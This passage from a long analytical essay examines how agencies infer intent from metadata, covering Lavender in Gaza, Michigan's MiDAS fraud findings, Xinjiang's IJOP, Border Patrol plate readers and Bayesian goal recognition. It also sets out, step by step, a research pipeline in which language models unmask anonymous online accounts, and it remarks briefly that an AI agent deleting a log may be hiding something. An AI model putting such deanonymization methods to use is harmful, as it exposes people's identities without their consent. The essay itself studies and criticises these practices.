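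Shalizi and Thomas's objection applies to the 63% figure. People arrested together may live on the same block or have the same enemies, and a model can't fully separate the effects of such similarities from contagion without data on all of them. The prediction can still work if the pattern continues, whatever its cause.

Data on people's contacts predicts who will be shot better than it could predict who intends to shoot. A rival may shoot someone in revenge for what a friend did, or aim at one person in a car and hit another, even if the victim never intended any violence. Shooting victims are also easier to count than shooters, many of whom are never caught, so a model trained on arrests would partly learn whom the police tend to arrest. Green and colleagues tested their model only on who was shot.

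### Lavender

The most serious reported use of contacts as evidence is in Gaza. Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. They described a program called Lavender that collected information on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

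The exact inputs are not public. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, describes a similar machine. It lists suspicious features such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a 2023 presentation by another officer of the unit, which it believes describes Lavender or a tool based on the same technology. The program learned from people already labeled as militants and a much larger group of unlabeled people, then searched the larger group for people who resembled the labeled militants. As with SKYNET's random phones, the unlabeled group may have included some actual militants.

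According to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. After this check, about two weeks into the war, the army let officers act on Lavender's results without reviewing the underlying intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was a man.

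The reported 10% error rate is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, which means a precision of 90%. If that rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 of them were not members. That would be roughly 0.16% of the other residents of Gaza, close to the 0.18% false positive rate in SKYNET's test. Lavender's precision would be far higher than SKYNET's mainly because militants are much more common in Gaza than al-Qaeda couriers were in Pakistan. But 3,700 errors is a lot when each may lead to an airstrike on someone's home.

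The true error rate may also have been higher, because the 90% figure may not hold at a lower threshold. A senior officer told Abraham that on days without enough targets, the army lowered the score needed for an attack. The program then marked more police and civil defense workers.

The training labels were also a problem. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defense workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. The program could then match its labels perfectly and still pick out people who had never fought. Sources said Lavender had also marked militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. A 20-second check that the target was male would not have caught most of these errors.

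The Israeli army disputed this account in a statement, denying that it uses an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It said the "system" is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed targets. It also said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently.

The denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which the officer described using machine learning "for finding new terrorists" and said the military had first used the tool in Gaza in 2021. The 10% error rate and the 20-second checks rest on the anonymous officers' accounts, and the presentation does not confirm them. The directives don't refute those accounts, since officers may not have followed them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defense think tank, notes that nobody outside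 the army can fully assess such reports without access to its systems.

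## Telling apart intentions that produce the same behavior

Even if an analyst has complete records, has linked them to the right person and has not misread any contact, the person's intent may still be unclear, because different intentions can lead to the same actions. A man who withdraws his savings in cash may be about to buy a used car or leave his wife. An AI agent that deletes a log file may be hiding something or freeing up disk space.

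### Scoring goals by how well they explain the steps

AI researchers call the task of working out someone's aim from their actions goal recognition. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, turned it into a calculation. The observer starts with a list of possible goals and a probability for each. For every goal *G*, a planning program finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed steps *O* and the cheapest plan that doesn't. The method then compares their costs:

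Δ = cost(*G* with *O*) − cost(*G* without *O*)

P(*O* given *G*) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

The number β sets how strongly the person prefers efficient plans. If the observed steps would be a long detour on the way to *G*, Δ is large and *G* gets a low score. If *G* is hard to reach without those steps, Δ is negative and *G* gets a high score. Each goal's new probability is its score times its starting probability, rescaled so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

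In one of their examples, a walker on a grid can move one square up, down, left or right, and the first move is up. Destination M is straight ahead, while L and R are ahead to either side. Suppose M is four squares up, L and R are each four up and three across, and β is 1. Reaching M takes four moves with that first step and six without it, because the walker would have to step aside and come back. Reaching L or R takes seven moves either way. The step therefore has a likelihood of 0.88 under M and 0.5 under L or R. If all three destinations start out equally likely, the step raises M's probability from 33% to 47% and lowers the others to 27% each.

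The first step is consistent with all three destinations. It makes M more likely only because people heading to M would take that step more often than people heading to the other two. So an investigator who says that someone's actions "fit" a plot still needs to ask how often people with other aims would do the same things.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on simulated agents, including a hacker attacking several servers. In the test most like metadata analysis, the program had to infer a student's goal solely from the student's changes of location on a campus. Given 10% of the student's actions, the version that found optimal plans ranked the true goal first, or tied for first, 93% of the time. Given 30% or more, it always did. But the program had only two goals to choose between, one of which was always the true one, and each activity took place only in certain locations.

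A real investigator has to write the list of possible explanations. If it contains only "courier" and "drug smuggler", their probabilities have to add up to 100%, so a reporter will be classified as one or the other.

### A reporter and a courier

Suppose a man travels to a border town every month, spends a night in each of two nearby villages and goes home. From other evidence, an analyst believes he is either a courier for a militant group or a reporter who covers it, with a 20% probability that he is a courier (odds of 1 to 4). In any month, 60% of such couriers and 60% of such reporters would make this trip. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.6 = 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 4. A year of identical trips doesn't change the odds either, because the combined likelihood ratio is 1¹² = 1.

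The travel pattern may separate both groups from everyone else very well, which is probably why the journalist Ahmad Zaidan scored so highly in SKYNET. To separate the groups from each other, the analyst needs evidence that one group would produce more often than the other. The figures in the table are invented.

| Further fact | Chance if a courier | Chance if a reporter | Probability he is a courier |
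|---|---|---|---|
| He makes the same trip again | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| A news report from the villages appears under his name | 2% | 80% | 0.6% |
| He hands a sealed package to the same man on each visit | 50% | 1% | 93% |

Neither of the useful facts would appear in his phone's location records, but metadata can help when circumstances change. If his editor sends someone else to cover the group and he keeps making the trips, he probably wasn't making them only for the news. Intent is defined by what he would do if the trips no longer served their supposed purpose, and the reassignment is a natural test of that.

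He could also be a courier who works as a reporter for cover. The 2% in the table would then be far too low, and the analyst's list should include "both".

### Why behavior alone can't settle the question

The extra facts help only because the analyst assumes that reporters usually try to publish and couriers usually try to deliver. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

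A person's behavior can be modeled with two unknowns, a reward function and a planner. The reward function, *R*, gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. The planner, *p*, turns those values into actions and includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer can see only the resulting behavior, *p*(*R*). For any behavior and any goal, some planner would produce that behavior from that goal. A chess player who loses every game may be trying to win but lack skill, or may be losing on purpose. This problem remains even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, which is far more than any log contains.

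Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior may not reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal (*R*) and the planner (*p*) together. On this measure, "wants to win and chooses badly" is about as simple as "wants to lose and chooses well", because reversing the signs of both *R* and *p* turns one into the other. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person has no goals and just follows a fixed rule, or that they want, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing. A realistic explanation is probably longer because it has to specify which actions were mistakes, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it.

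In their poker example, Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls, which means matching his bet and comparing cards, instead of folding and giving up the hand. She may want Bob's money and trust the odds, which favor her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Calling is rational in both cases, even though the goals are opposites.

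We could learn more by watching what Alice does when she knows that Bob has the better hand. She should fold if she wants money and call if she wants to flatter him. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people could tell the two motives apart this way, but point out that anyone doing so would already be assuming a great deal about how humans behave.

Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair" and hope that a few assumptions about goals and planning, combined with enough data, will be sufficient to infer the rest. Modest assumptions often work in practice. For example, someone who runs towards a bus stop as the bus pulls in almost certainly wants to catch the bus. Ramírez and Geffner's method depends on a similar assumption, that people usually prefer more efficient plans. The proof is therefore a good reason to ask what a claim about intent assumes, especially about how often people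 make mistakes, but a poor reason to dismiss every such claim.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud. Fraud requires intent, and the agency also used the software to determine whether claimants had it. Claimants later sued, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan summarized their complaint's description of the process in a 2018 opinion, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*.

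MiDAS compared claimants' statements with their employers' records. Employers' figures could cover a whole quarter, so the software spread the income evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other nine. She truthfully reported no income for those nine weeks. MiDAS would calculate that she had earned $400 in each of them and flag her claim.

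The system then sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account, asking whether they had intentionally given false information to get benefits. It did not explain why they were under suspicion. If the claimant chose certain answers, or didn't reply within ten days, MiDAS recorded that they had knowingly and intentionally deceived the agency. They then had to repay the benefits and pay a penalty of four times that amount.

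Failing to answer the MiDAS questionnaire was very weak evidence of intent. MiDAS reviewed claims going back six years, and many claimants had stopped checking their accounts. Honest and dishonest people who never saw the questionnaire were equally unlikely to answer it, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and reviewed a first batch of 22,427. It overturned 93% of them, according to FOX 17 (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) puts the number overturned at 20,965. The 93% "error rate" therefore means a precision of about 7%, not a false positive rate of 93%.

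The final count was somewhat better. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) covers 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled. The investigators may have prevented some errors, but the computer may also have sent them different kinds of cases.

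The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. If so, MiDAS often detected real overpayments, and its main error was classifying them as fraud. The agency had an interest in describing its errors this way, since it implies that most of the people it accused owed money.

### Phones switched off in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, in northwestern China, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). It combines data on residents' phones, identity cards, vehicles and electricity use, and sends officials to investigate people it flags. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), researchers reverse-engineered a copy of the officials' app. They had no password, so they could study its menus and source code but not live data.

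The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, including people whose households used an abnormal amount of electricity and people who didn't socialize with their neighbors and seldom used the front door.

The app allowed some innocent explanations. An official checking high electricity use could choose "renovation" or "farmer" from a menu. If a vehicle had disappeared from the records, the official could note that it was under repair or that the owner had lent it to someone. But a resident with no explanation for the electricity counted as suspicious, and the checks were often careless. One official told Human Rights Watch (*China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims*, 2020) that staff had too many checks to do them properly. They would ask a missing villager a leading question, such as whether he had been working in the fields, and write down that everything was fine. This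 spared some people from detention but did not test the suspicion. The official also said that arrest quotas had led them to detain people "randomly" and accuse them of extremism.

The 2020 analysis examines the Aksu List, a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 people whom officials detained between 2016 and 2018, apparently after IJOP had flagged them. The stated reasons include studying the Quran without permission, having no fixed address and "switching off their phone repeatedly". IJOP flagged one woman, Ms. T, for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached her sister. Police had asked Ms. T about this sister during her interrogation, so they probably knew the innocent explanation and detained her anyway.

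Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detentions, but did not accuse any of these people of committing, supporting or planning violence. About four in five of them were on the list because of a relative. The Intercept (2021) found in a police database from Ürümqi, the regional capital, that the authorities had flagged former residents as terrorists after those residents applied for asylum abroad.

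Even if plotters switch off their phones more often than other people, plotters are so rare that nearly everyone who does it is innocent.

The Aksu List can't show how often IJOP was wrong, because it leaves out the people whom officials investigated and released. Many of its accusations, such as "generally acting suspiciously" and being "untrustworthy", are also impossible to check because they don't name any outcome the person supposedly intended. Human Rights Watch concludes that fighting real terrorism was not a central goal of the system, although the Chinese authorities say that such technology targets criminals "with precision". If Human Rights Watch is right, IJOP was mainly a way to control people, and the claims about their intentions served as a justification.

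### How courts infer intent

Indirect evidence of intent can still be good evidence. Defendants rarely announce their plans, so courts routinely convict people on circumstantial evidence. Many frauds and murders would be impossible to prove without it.

Suppose Bob burned down his garage for the insurance money but says the fire was an accident. Prosecutors show that he raised his insurance cover a week earlier, moved his tools to a friend's house, and bought gasoline although his car is electric. Suppose the first fact is five times as likely if he planned the fire as if he didn't, and each of the others is ten times as likely. If the facts are independent, they multiply the odds that he planned it by 5 × 10 × 10 = 500.

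Bob's lawyer replies that Bob was about to move house, which could explain both the insurance and the tools. If it does, only the gasoline still counts against him, and the 500 falls to 10. The prosecutors can then check whether Bob had booked a moving van or looked for somewhere to live. If he had done neither, the explanation looks invented and the evidence counts against him almost as strongly as before.

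Criminal trials encourage this kind of testing. The defendant, who knows most about why they acted, learns what the evidence is, can question witnesses and can offer another explanation. The prosecution has to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, so the court should acquit if the prosecution can't rule out a plausible innocent explanation. Courts still make mistakes about intent, and nobody knows how often.

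A benefits agency doesn't have to meet the criminal standard, but it can still ask claimants to explain. The woman in the MiDAS example could have resolved her case by saying when her job ended. Claimants formally had that chance. In their 2023 appeal ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the judges noted that the questionnaires had room for a statement, and that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and could appeal before the state took any money. The court granted two supervisors immunity without deciding whether the forms were constitutional.

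According to the complaint, many other claimants learned of the finding only after the 30-day appeal deadline. The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program* cites a state audit in which the computer's fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals, while 64% ended in a reversal or dismissal. People with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so these figures don't apply to everyone MiDAS accused. Michigan has since banned fraud findings that rest only on discrepancies found by a computer. The legal scholar Michele Gilman argues that due process and other existing protections are inadequate against automated fraud detection in welfare programs.

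People IJOP flagged had no lawyer and no trial. Officials sent one man on the Aksu List to a camp because suspicion of him "cannot be eliminated", although a criminal court would have had to release him for that same reason.

### When people know what the authorities flag

People who learn what counts as suspicious often stop doing it, whether or not they have anything to hide. Starting in 2016–17, as China expanded surveillance and internment, contact between Uyghurs abroad and their families at home collapsed, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *How China's transnational surveillance is isolating Uyghur families*. Coda Story describes a woman whose phone stopped working when she reached Turkey in June 2016. When she got it working again, all her friends and family had removed her from their contacts on the messaging app WeChat. People who stayed in touch also became more guarded.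 Many told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything substantial to family or neighbors, so even the content of their messages would have revealed less about them.

Such changes can make an old likelihood ratio useless. Suppose that 40% of plotters and 5% of other people receive calls from abroad, a ratio of 8. Once the authorities start detaining people for such calls, almost all the plotters switch to another way of communicating. Only 1% of plotters still receive calls from abroad, compared with 2% of other people, who get them from relatives. The ratio is now 0.5, so a call from abroad is slight evidence of innocence. An agency that kept using the old ratio would mostly flag people who were talking to relatives.

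People can also mislead an observer deliberately. The walker on the grid who is heading for L can step upwards first without lengthening the route, which makes M look like the most likely destination. A courier who knows that the police ignore reporters might get a press card. Goal recognition becomes less reliable in such cases because people choose actions partly for their effect on the observer, and may take a longer route to hide their destination.

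One of the 36 types of people listed in the Xinjiang app was those who had stopped using smartphones, so giving up a phone to avoid being flagged could get a resident flagged.

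## What AI changes in surveillance by metadata

SKYNET compared phones on 80 measures that its analysts had chosen. A language model can also read forum posts, police reports and other text that doesn't fit in a spreadsheet, connect them with records of trips or payments, and write an account of a person. An agency can repeat this for millions of people, because each account may cost only a few dollars.

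### Finding the person behind an account

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how often language models could name the person behind an online profile. They began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities were known because their profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarized each user's posts and removed names, links and usernames. An AI agent then searched the web for the person described. It named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. It gave no name for nearly all the others. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

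These users were probably easier to find than most, since they hadn't tried to hide. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic, an AI company, had published after removing some details to protect the participants. The researchers ran the agent on interviews with 33 scientists who had described their past research, and it proposed names for 11. They judged nine of the names correct and found that the transcripts contradicted the other two. They had no independent record of who the scientists were, so those nine identifications are not certain.

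For larger searches, the researchers built a program that looked for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. It worked in four steps:

1. A language model summarizes what each person has revealed about themselves.
2. The program converts the summaries into lists of numbers and finds the 100 accounts most similar to the LinkedIn profile.
3. One model picks the likeliest account, or none, and a stronger model checks the choice.
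4. The stronger model gives a confidence score, and the researchers accept only matches above a threshold.

A higher threshold makes the accepted matches more reliable but misses more people. The table gives the share of people matched when 99% of the accepted matches were correct. In the two Reddit tests, the researchers split each user's posts into two profiles and tried to match them. The steps differed slightly between tests.

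| Test | People sought | Accounts searched | Matched by language models | Matched by an older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 987 | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit, posts from before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | About 33% | Close to 0% |
| Reddit, film reviews in different communities | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |

The film test was the hardest because almost half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places. At a lower threshold, with 90% precision, the program matched 3% of users with one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more. The researchers used models such as GPT-5.2, and newer ones would probably do better.

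The 99% precision depends on everyone in the test having an account to find. In the LinkedIn test, the program matched 45.1% of people correctly and about 0.46% wrongly. If an investigator ran it on 100,000 people, only 1,000 of whom had an account, and it still matched 0.46% of people wrongly, it would make 451 correct matches and about 456 wrong ones. About half of its matches would then be wrong.

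The models in these experiments also relied mainly on content, meaning what people wrote. In the one-year test, the older method used only metadata, the list of communities each person had posted in, and identified almost nobody. The metadata may still have been useful, because the older method was also a weaker way of matching. The results don't show how well a language model would do with phone logs or travel records.

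All the experiments measured whether the models found the right person, not whether they could infer intent. The models inferred things like jobs and interests to find that person, but the researchers didn't score those inferences. To test inferences about intent, researchers would need people whose plans they had established independently, including many who looked suspicious but had planned nothing wrong.

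### How the Border Patrol chooses drivers

The US Border Patrol already uses travel records to guess which drivers are smuggling. The fullest public account is *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation based on thousands of pages of records and on interviews with eight former officials and others.

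The program began about a decade ago. Cameras, many of them hidden in traffic barrels, photograph the license plates of passing cars, and software records each plate number and location. An algorithm flags cars based on their origin, destination and route, and a person can inspect the flagged pattern. Short trips to the border region, back roads and rental cars can attract suspicion. Tau and Burke could not find out how the algorithm defines an odd route or a quick turnaround.

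The cameras also cover places far from Mexico, such as the Detroit area. The Border Patrol has had access to plate readers run by other agencies and private companies, including at least 1,600 in 22 states through Flock Safety. Flock has since said it paused its pilot programs with the agency.

When a car looks suspicious, Border Patrol agents may ask local police to stop it. The police then give the driver another reason for the stop, such as slight speeding or an air freshener that blocks the view. Officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops because they conceal the Border Patrol's tip.

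In 2022, Alek Schott drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, and spent the night in a hotel about 80 miles from the border. In the morning he met a female colleague there and they drove to a business meeting. At the Border Patrol's request, Bexar County sheriff's deputies stopped him on his way home, supposedly for drifting over the line at the edge of the road. They held him for more than an hour, searched his truck and found nothing. According to the Institute for Justice's *Original Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Retrospective Relief* (2023), filed by Schott's lawyers, video shows he stayed in his lane.

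The agents had the right man and the right trip but were wrong about its purpose.

Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo's stop had worse consequences. He was driving packages from immigrant families in South Carolina towards Mexico in February 2025 when Texas police, at Border Patrol's request, stopped him for doing 50 mph in a 45 mph zone. They found no contraband but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering and organized crime because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His employer said the money came from customers, who usually paid in cash. Prosecutors never charged him, and his employer estimates the legal fees at $20,000.

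US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, says that plate readers help it identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that strict policies, federal law and constitutional protections govern their use. It won't describe the system in detail, citing national security. Keeping the criteria secret makes sense, because smugglers who knew which routes attracted attention would choose others. But that reason doesn't apply to error rates, since a smuggler would gain very little from knowing that, say, 20% of the stops had found contraband.

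### How accurate the flags are

CBP has not published any error rates for the program. In a November 2025 letter, Senator Edward Markey (2025) asked the agency for its accuracy tests and how many cases it had later judged incorrect or unjustified.

Informal estimates vary widely. A former agent in California told Tau and Burke that the program found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official from another sector didn't know of any successful stop based solely on plate patterns. After finding nothing in Schott's truck, deputy Joel Babb said "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". If he meant stops like Schott's, that implies a precision of about 10%.

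These people may all be telling the truth about different groups of drivers. An experienced agent who picks a few cars from a long list of flagged ones could well be right more often than the algorithm. Even a success rate of 10% wouldn't by itself show that the flags add anything, because random searches on the same roads would find some drugs too.

Cox (2026) revealed more about the program in *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*. The Border Patrol has Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams that also examine people's finances. In May, an analyst on one of these teams sent information about Kyle Olson to the Montana Highway Patrol. An officer stopped Olson, citing a partly obstructed license plate. The car contained cannabis products, which Olson said he was taking home to Wisconsin from the licensed California farm where he works. The authorities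 charged him with driving under the influence and later with possession with intent to distribute.

The search found drugs, but it is unclear whether Olson's finances were good evidence of them. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* reports that the analyst had also reviewed Olson's arrest and criminal history, which alone might have prompted the tip. Finding the cannabis also doesn't establish whether he meant to sell it. CBP refused to explain how it had acquired the financial records, according to *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, an analysis by the privacy group EPIC.

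In September 2026 a federal jury found Bexar County liable for Schott's stop. According to *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026), the verdict centered on evidence that Schott had not committed the traffic violation and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. The jury therefore made no finding about the algorithm's accuracy. US courts generally allow police to stop a driver who has broken a traffic rule, whatever the officer's motive, so the county would have had a much stronger defense if Schott had committed the violation.

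### Wrong inferences and right ones

Schott suffered because of a wrong inference, but correct inferences could also harm people. Plate readers could identify a woman who crosses a state line for an abortion or an official who meets a journalist. Markey's letter mentions abortion patients, journalists, activists and political opponents among the people the cameras could expose.

Better accuracy reduces the first harm and increases the second. Suppose a government department wants to know which employee leaked a document to a reporter. A crude program flags ten people, including the source, while a better one flags only the source. The better program spares nine innocent employees from suspicion, but the source can no longer hide among them. Similarly, a program that could tell reporters from couriers might have cleared Ahmad Zaidan, but it could also have been used to look for the people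 who talk to reporters.

Protesters face this second harm. A complaint that EPIC (2026) published in July alleges that the Department of Homeland Security secretly collected records on people peacefully observing its agents. It quotes a memo telling agents to "capture all images, license plates, identifications". If the allegation is true, matching plates to names more accurately would make the policy more dangerous for the protesters.

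Supporters point out that plate readers can help find serious criminals and missing children. *The hidden surveillance network sending Californians’ license plates to Border Patrol* (Fry and Johnson, 2026) quotes a California resident who asked, "If you’re not doing anything illegal, why worry about it?" But Schott wasn't doing anything illegal either, and a protester or a patient who has broken no law may still have good reason to fear an official who knows where they went.

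An agency can use accuracy tests to find out how many innocent people it accuses, but the tests can't settle whether it should be looking for protesters at all. That question has to be addressed with limits on what the agency may search for and who may see the results.

### When a weak inference reads well

SKYNET produced only a numerical score, which an analyst would know needed explaining. A language model can produce both a score and an explanation, and a convincing explanation can make weak evidence seem strong.

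Lermen and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented example in which two anonymous reviewers praise the same film, and both mention an actor, a rooftop fight and neon lighting. The model matches the reviewers with 94% confidence because these are "three specific details unlikely to co-occur by chance". But all three details come from one scene, and anyone who enjoyed it might mention all of them, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

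The researchers could check for such mistakes because they knew which accounts matched, and they set their thresholds accordingly. An agency that asks a model how likely a driver is to be a smuggler can get an equally confident answer. But unless the agency knows the purposes of a large set of drivers, it can't tell whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

People tend to trust a model's answer more when its explanation is longer, even when the extra length does not make the answer more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues found this in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) by asking people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. The participants were judging answers to quiz and exam questions, so the effect on trained investigators could be smaller.

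Police can defer to a machine even when its result comes without an explanation. Gizmodo describes two Florida cases in which police relied on mistaken facial-recognition matches. One man spent 83 days in jail, and police jailed another despite evidence that he had been hundreds of miles away. Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds checking each person Lavender had marked. But reviewers don't always defer. Those who screened European air passengers rejected about four in five of the automated matches. Their job was to reject bad matches, and they could compare each one with other records.

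A reviewer of a machine-written account should therefore see the underlying records, preferably before reading the account. Having the model write the best innocent explanation of the same records would also help. For Schott, that would have been a business trip, which a call to his employer could have confirmed.

### What the law allows

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. A European program that flagged drivers based only on their routes might well fall under the ban, since EU law counts automated analysis of a person's movements as profiling.

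The ban has large gaps. It doesn't cover systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime when the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to that crime. It also doesn't cover tools that use known trafficking routes to predict where customs officers may find drugs, as long as they don't profile individuals. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. And because the ban concerns predictions of crime, it doesn't stop an agency from using AI to identify a journalist's source when the leak was legal. Those sources have to rely on other laws for protection, such as those on data protection and the press.

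The main recent US ruling is *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a geofence warrant, the kind that led to Jorge Molina's arrest, to get phone locations from Google. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. According to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026), the ruling applies even though police had sought only two hours of data. A 2018 decision had involved much longer periods.

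Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Okello Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in his Google location history because he had opted into it. The majority left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Police may therefore still be able to use geofence warrants, provided they are valid.

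The ruling does less to limit the Border Patrol's methods. Courts have generally allowed police to record license plates on public roads. The Institute for Justice's *Hampton Roads Residents Will Appeal Court Decision* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge upheld the warrantless use of more than 170 plate readers in Norfolk, Virginia, and that the residents who sued planned to appeal. Bank records have had weak constitutional protection since a 1976 Supreme Court decision. *Chatrie* also doesn't directly settle whether an agency may buy location data instead of demanding it. 404 Media's *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* describes an internal document showing that CBP had bought such data from the advertising industry.

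### Anthropic and the Defense Department

These gaps help explain a 2026 dispute over whether an AI company may restrict surveillance that the law permits. The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes". According to Axios's *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which allows the department to keep the company's products out of defense work.

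Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that the department called the restrictions unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered them. The department also objected to a supplier having a veto. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that operational control belongs to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company". A military that relies on a model has reason to worry about a supplier refusing a lawful task during an operation.

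Anthropic was concerned that its products could be used for mass surveillance. The department's first argument is weak on this point, because US law doesn't clearly prohibit an agency from combining plate records, financial data and purchased phone locations for millions of people. If "lawful" includes that, a contractual ban would prohibit surveillance that the law allows. The stronger objection is about who should decide, since voters can replace the politicians who write surveillance law but have no such control over a company's terms.

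Courts have disagreed about labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 to uphold a separate designation made under a different law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security tasks. At a hearing in May, one of the three judges, Karen Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

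The September ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems, and Anthropic said it was considering further review. Both cases were about the government's treatment of a supplier, so they don't settle how far the military may use AI to monitor Americans. The department can also turn to other suppliers. Canadian Lawyer reports that Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI had accepted the department's terms.

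## Judging whether a user of an AI service means harm

AI companies also have to judge whether their customers mean harm. A security tester hired by a bank to attack its network might ask a model to write an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break into a computer. A criminal who wants to rob the bank might send exactly the same request. Anthropic says the difference lies in the context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

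A company running an AI service has more evidence of intent than an agency searching phone records, because it has the conversation as well as the metadata. But a criminal probing a bank's systems can claim to work for the bank, and an honest tester may not mention the bank at all. Legitimate and harmful requests can also look alike in biology, since making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that sophisticated malicious users make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

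### What account records add

When a user's message is ambiguous, a company can look at the account that sent it. The table lists common signals and some innocent explanations for each.

| Signal | What it may show | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The account is new | A banned user has returned | Every honest customer was new once |
| Several accounts share a payment card | One person or organization pays for them | A family or an employer |
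| Several accounts share a network address | The users are in the same place or use the same service | An office, a university or a virtual private network (VPN) |
| Accounts send requests at the same moments | One program controls them | A business runs scheduled jobs |
| The volume is very high | The user has automated the requests | A firm is processing its archives |
| The account has a link to a banned one | The same person is using both | A colleague or flatmate, or the ban was a mistake |

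Most of these signals are evidence of who controls an account and whether several accounts belong together, but they are much weaker evidence of what the user wants. Even a stolen payment card, which suggests dishonesty, may only mean that the user wanted a free subscription.

### Anthropic's accusation of copying

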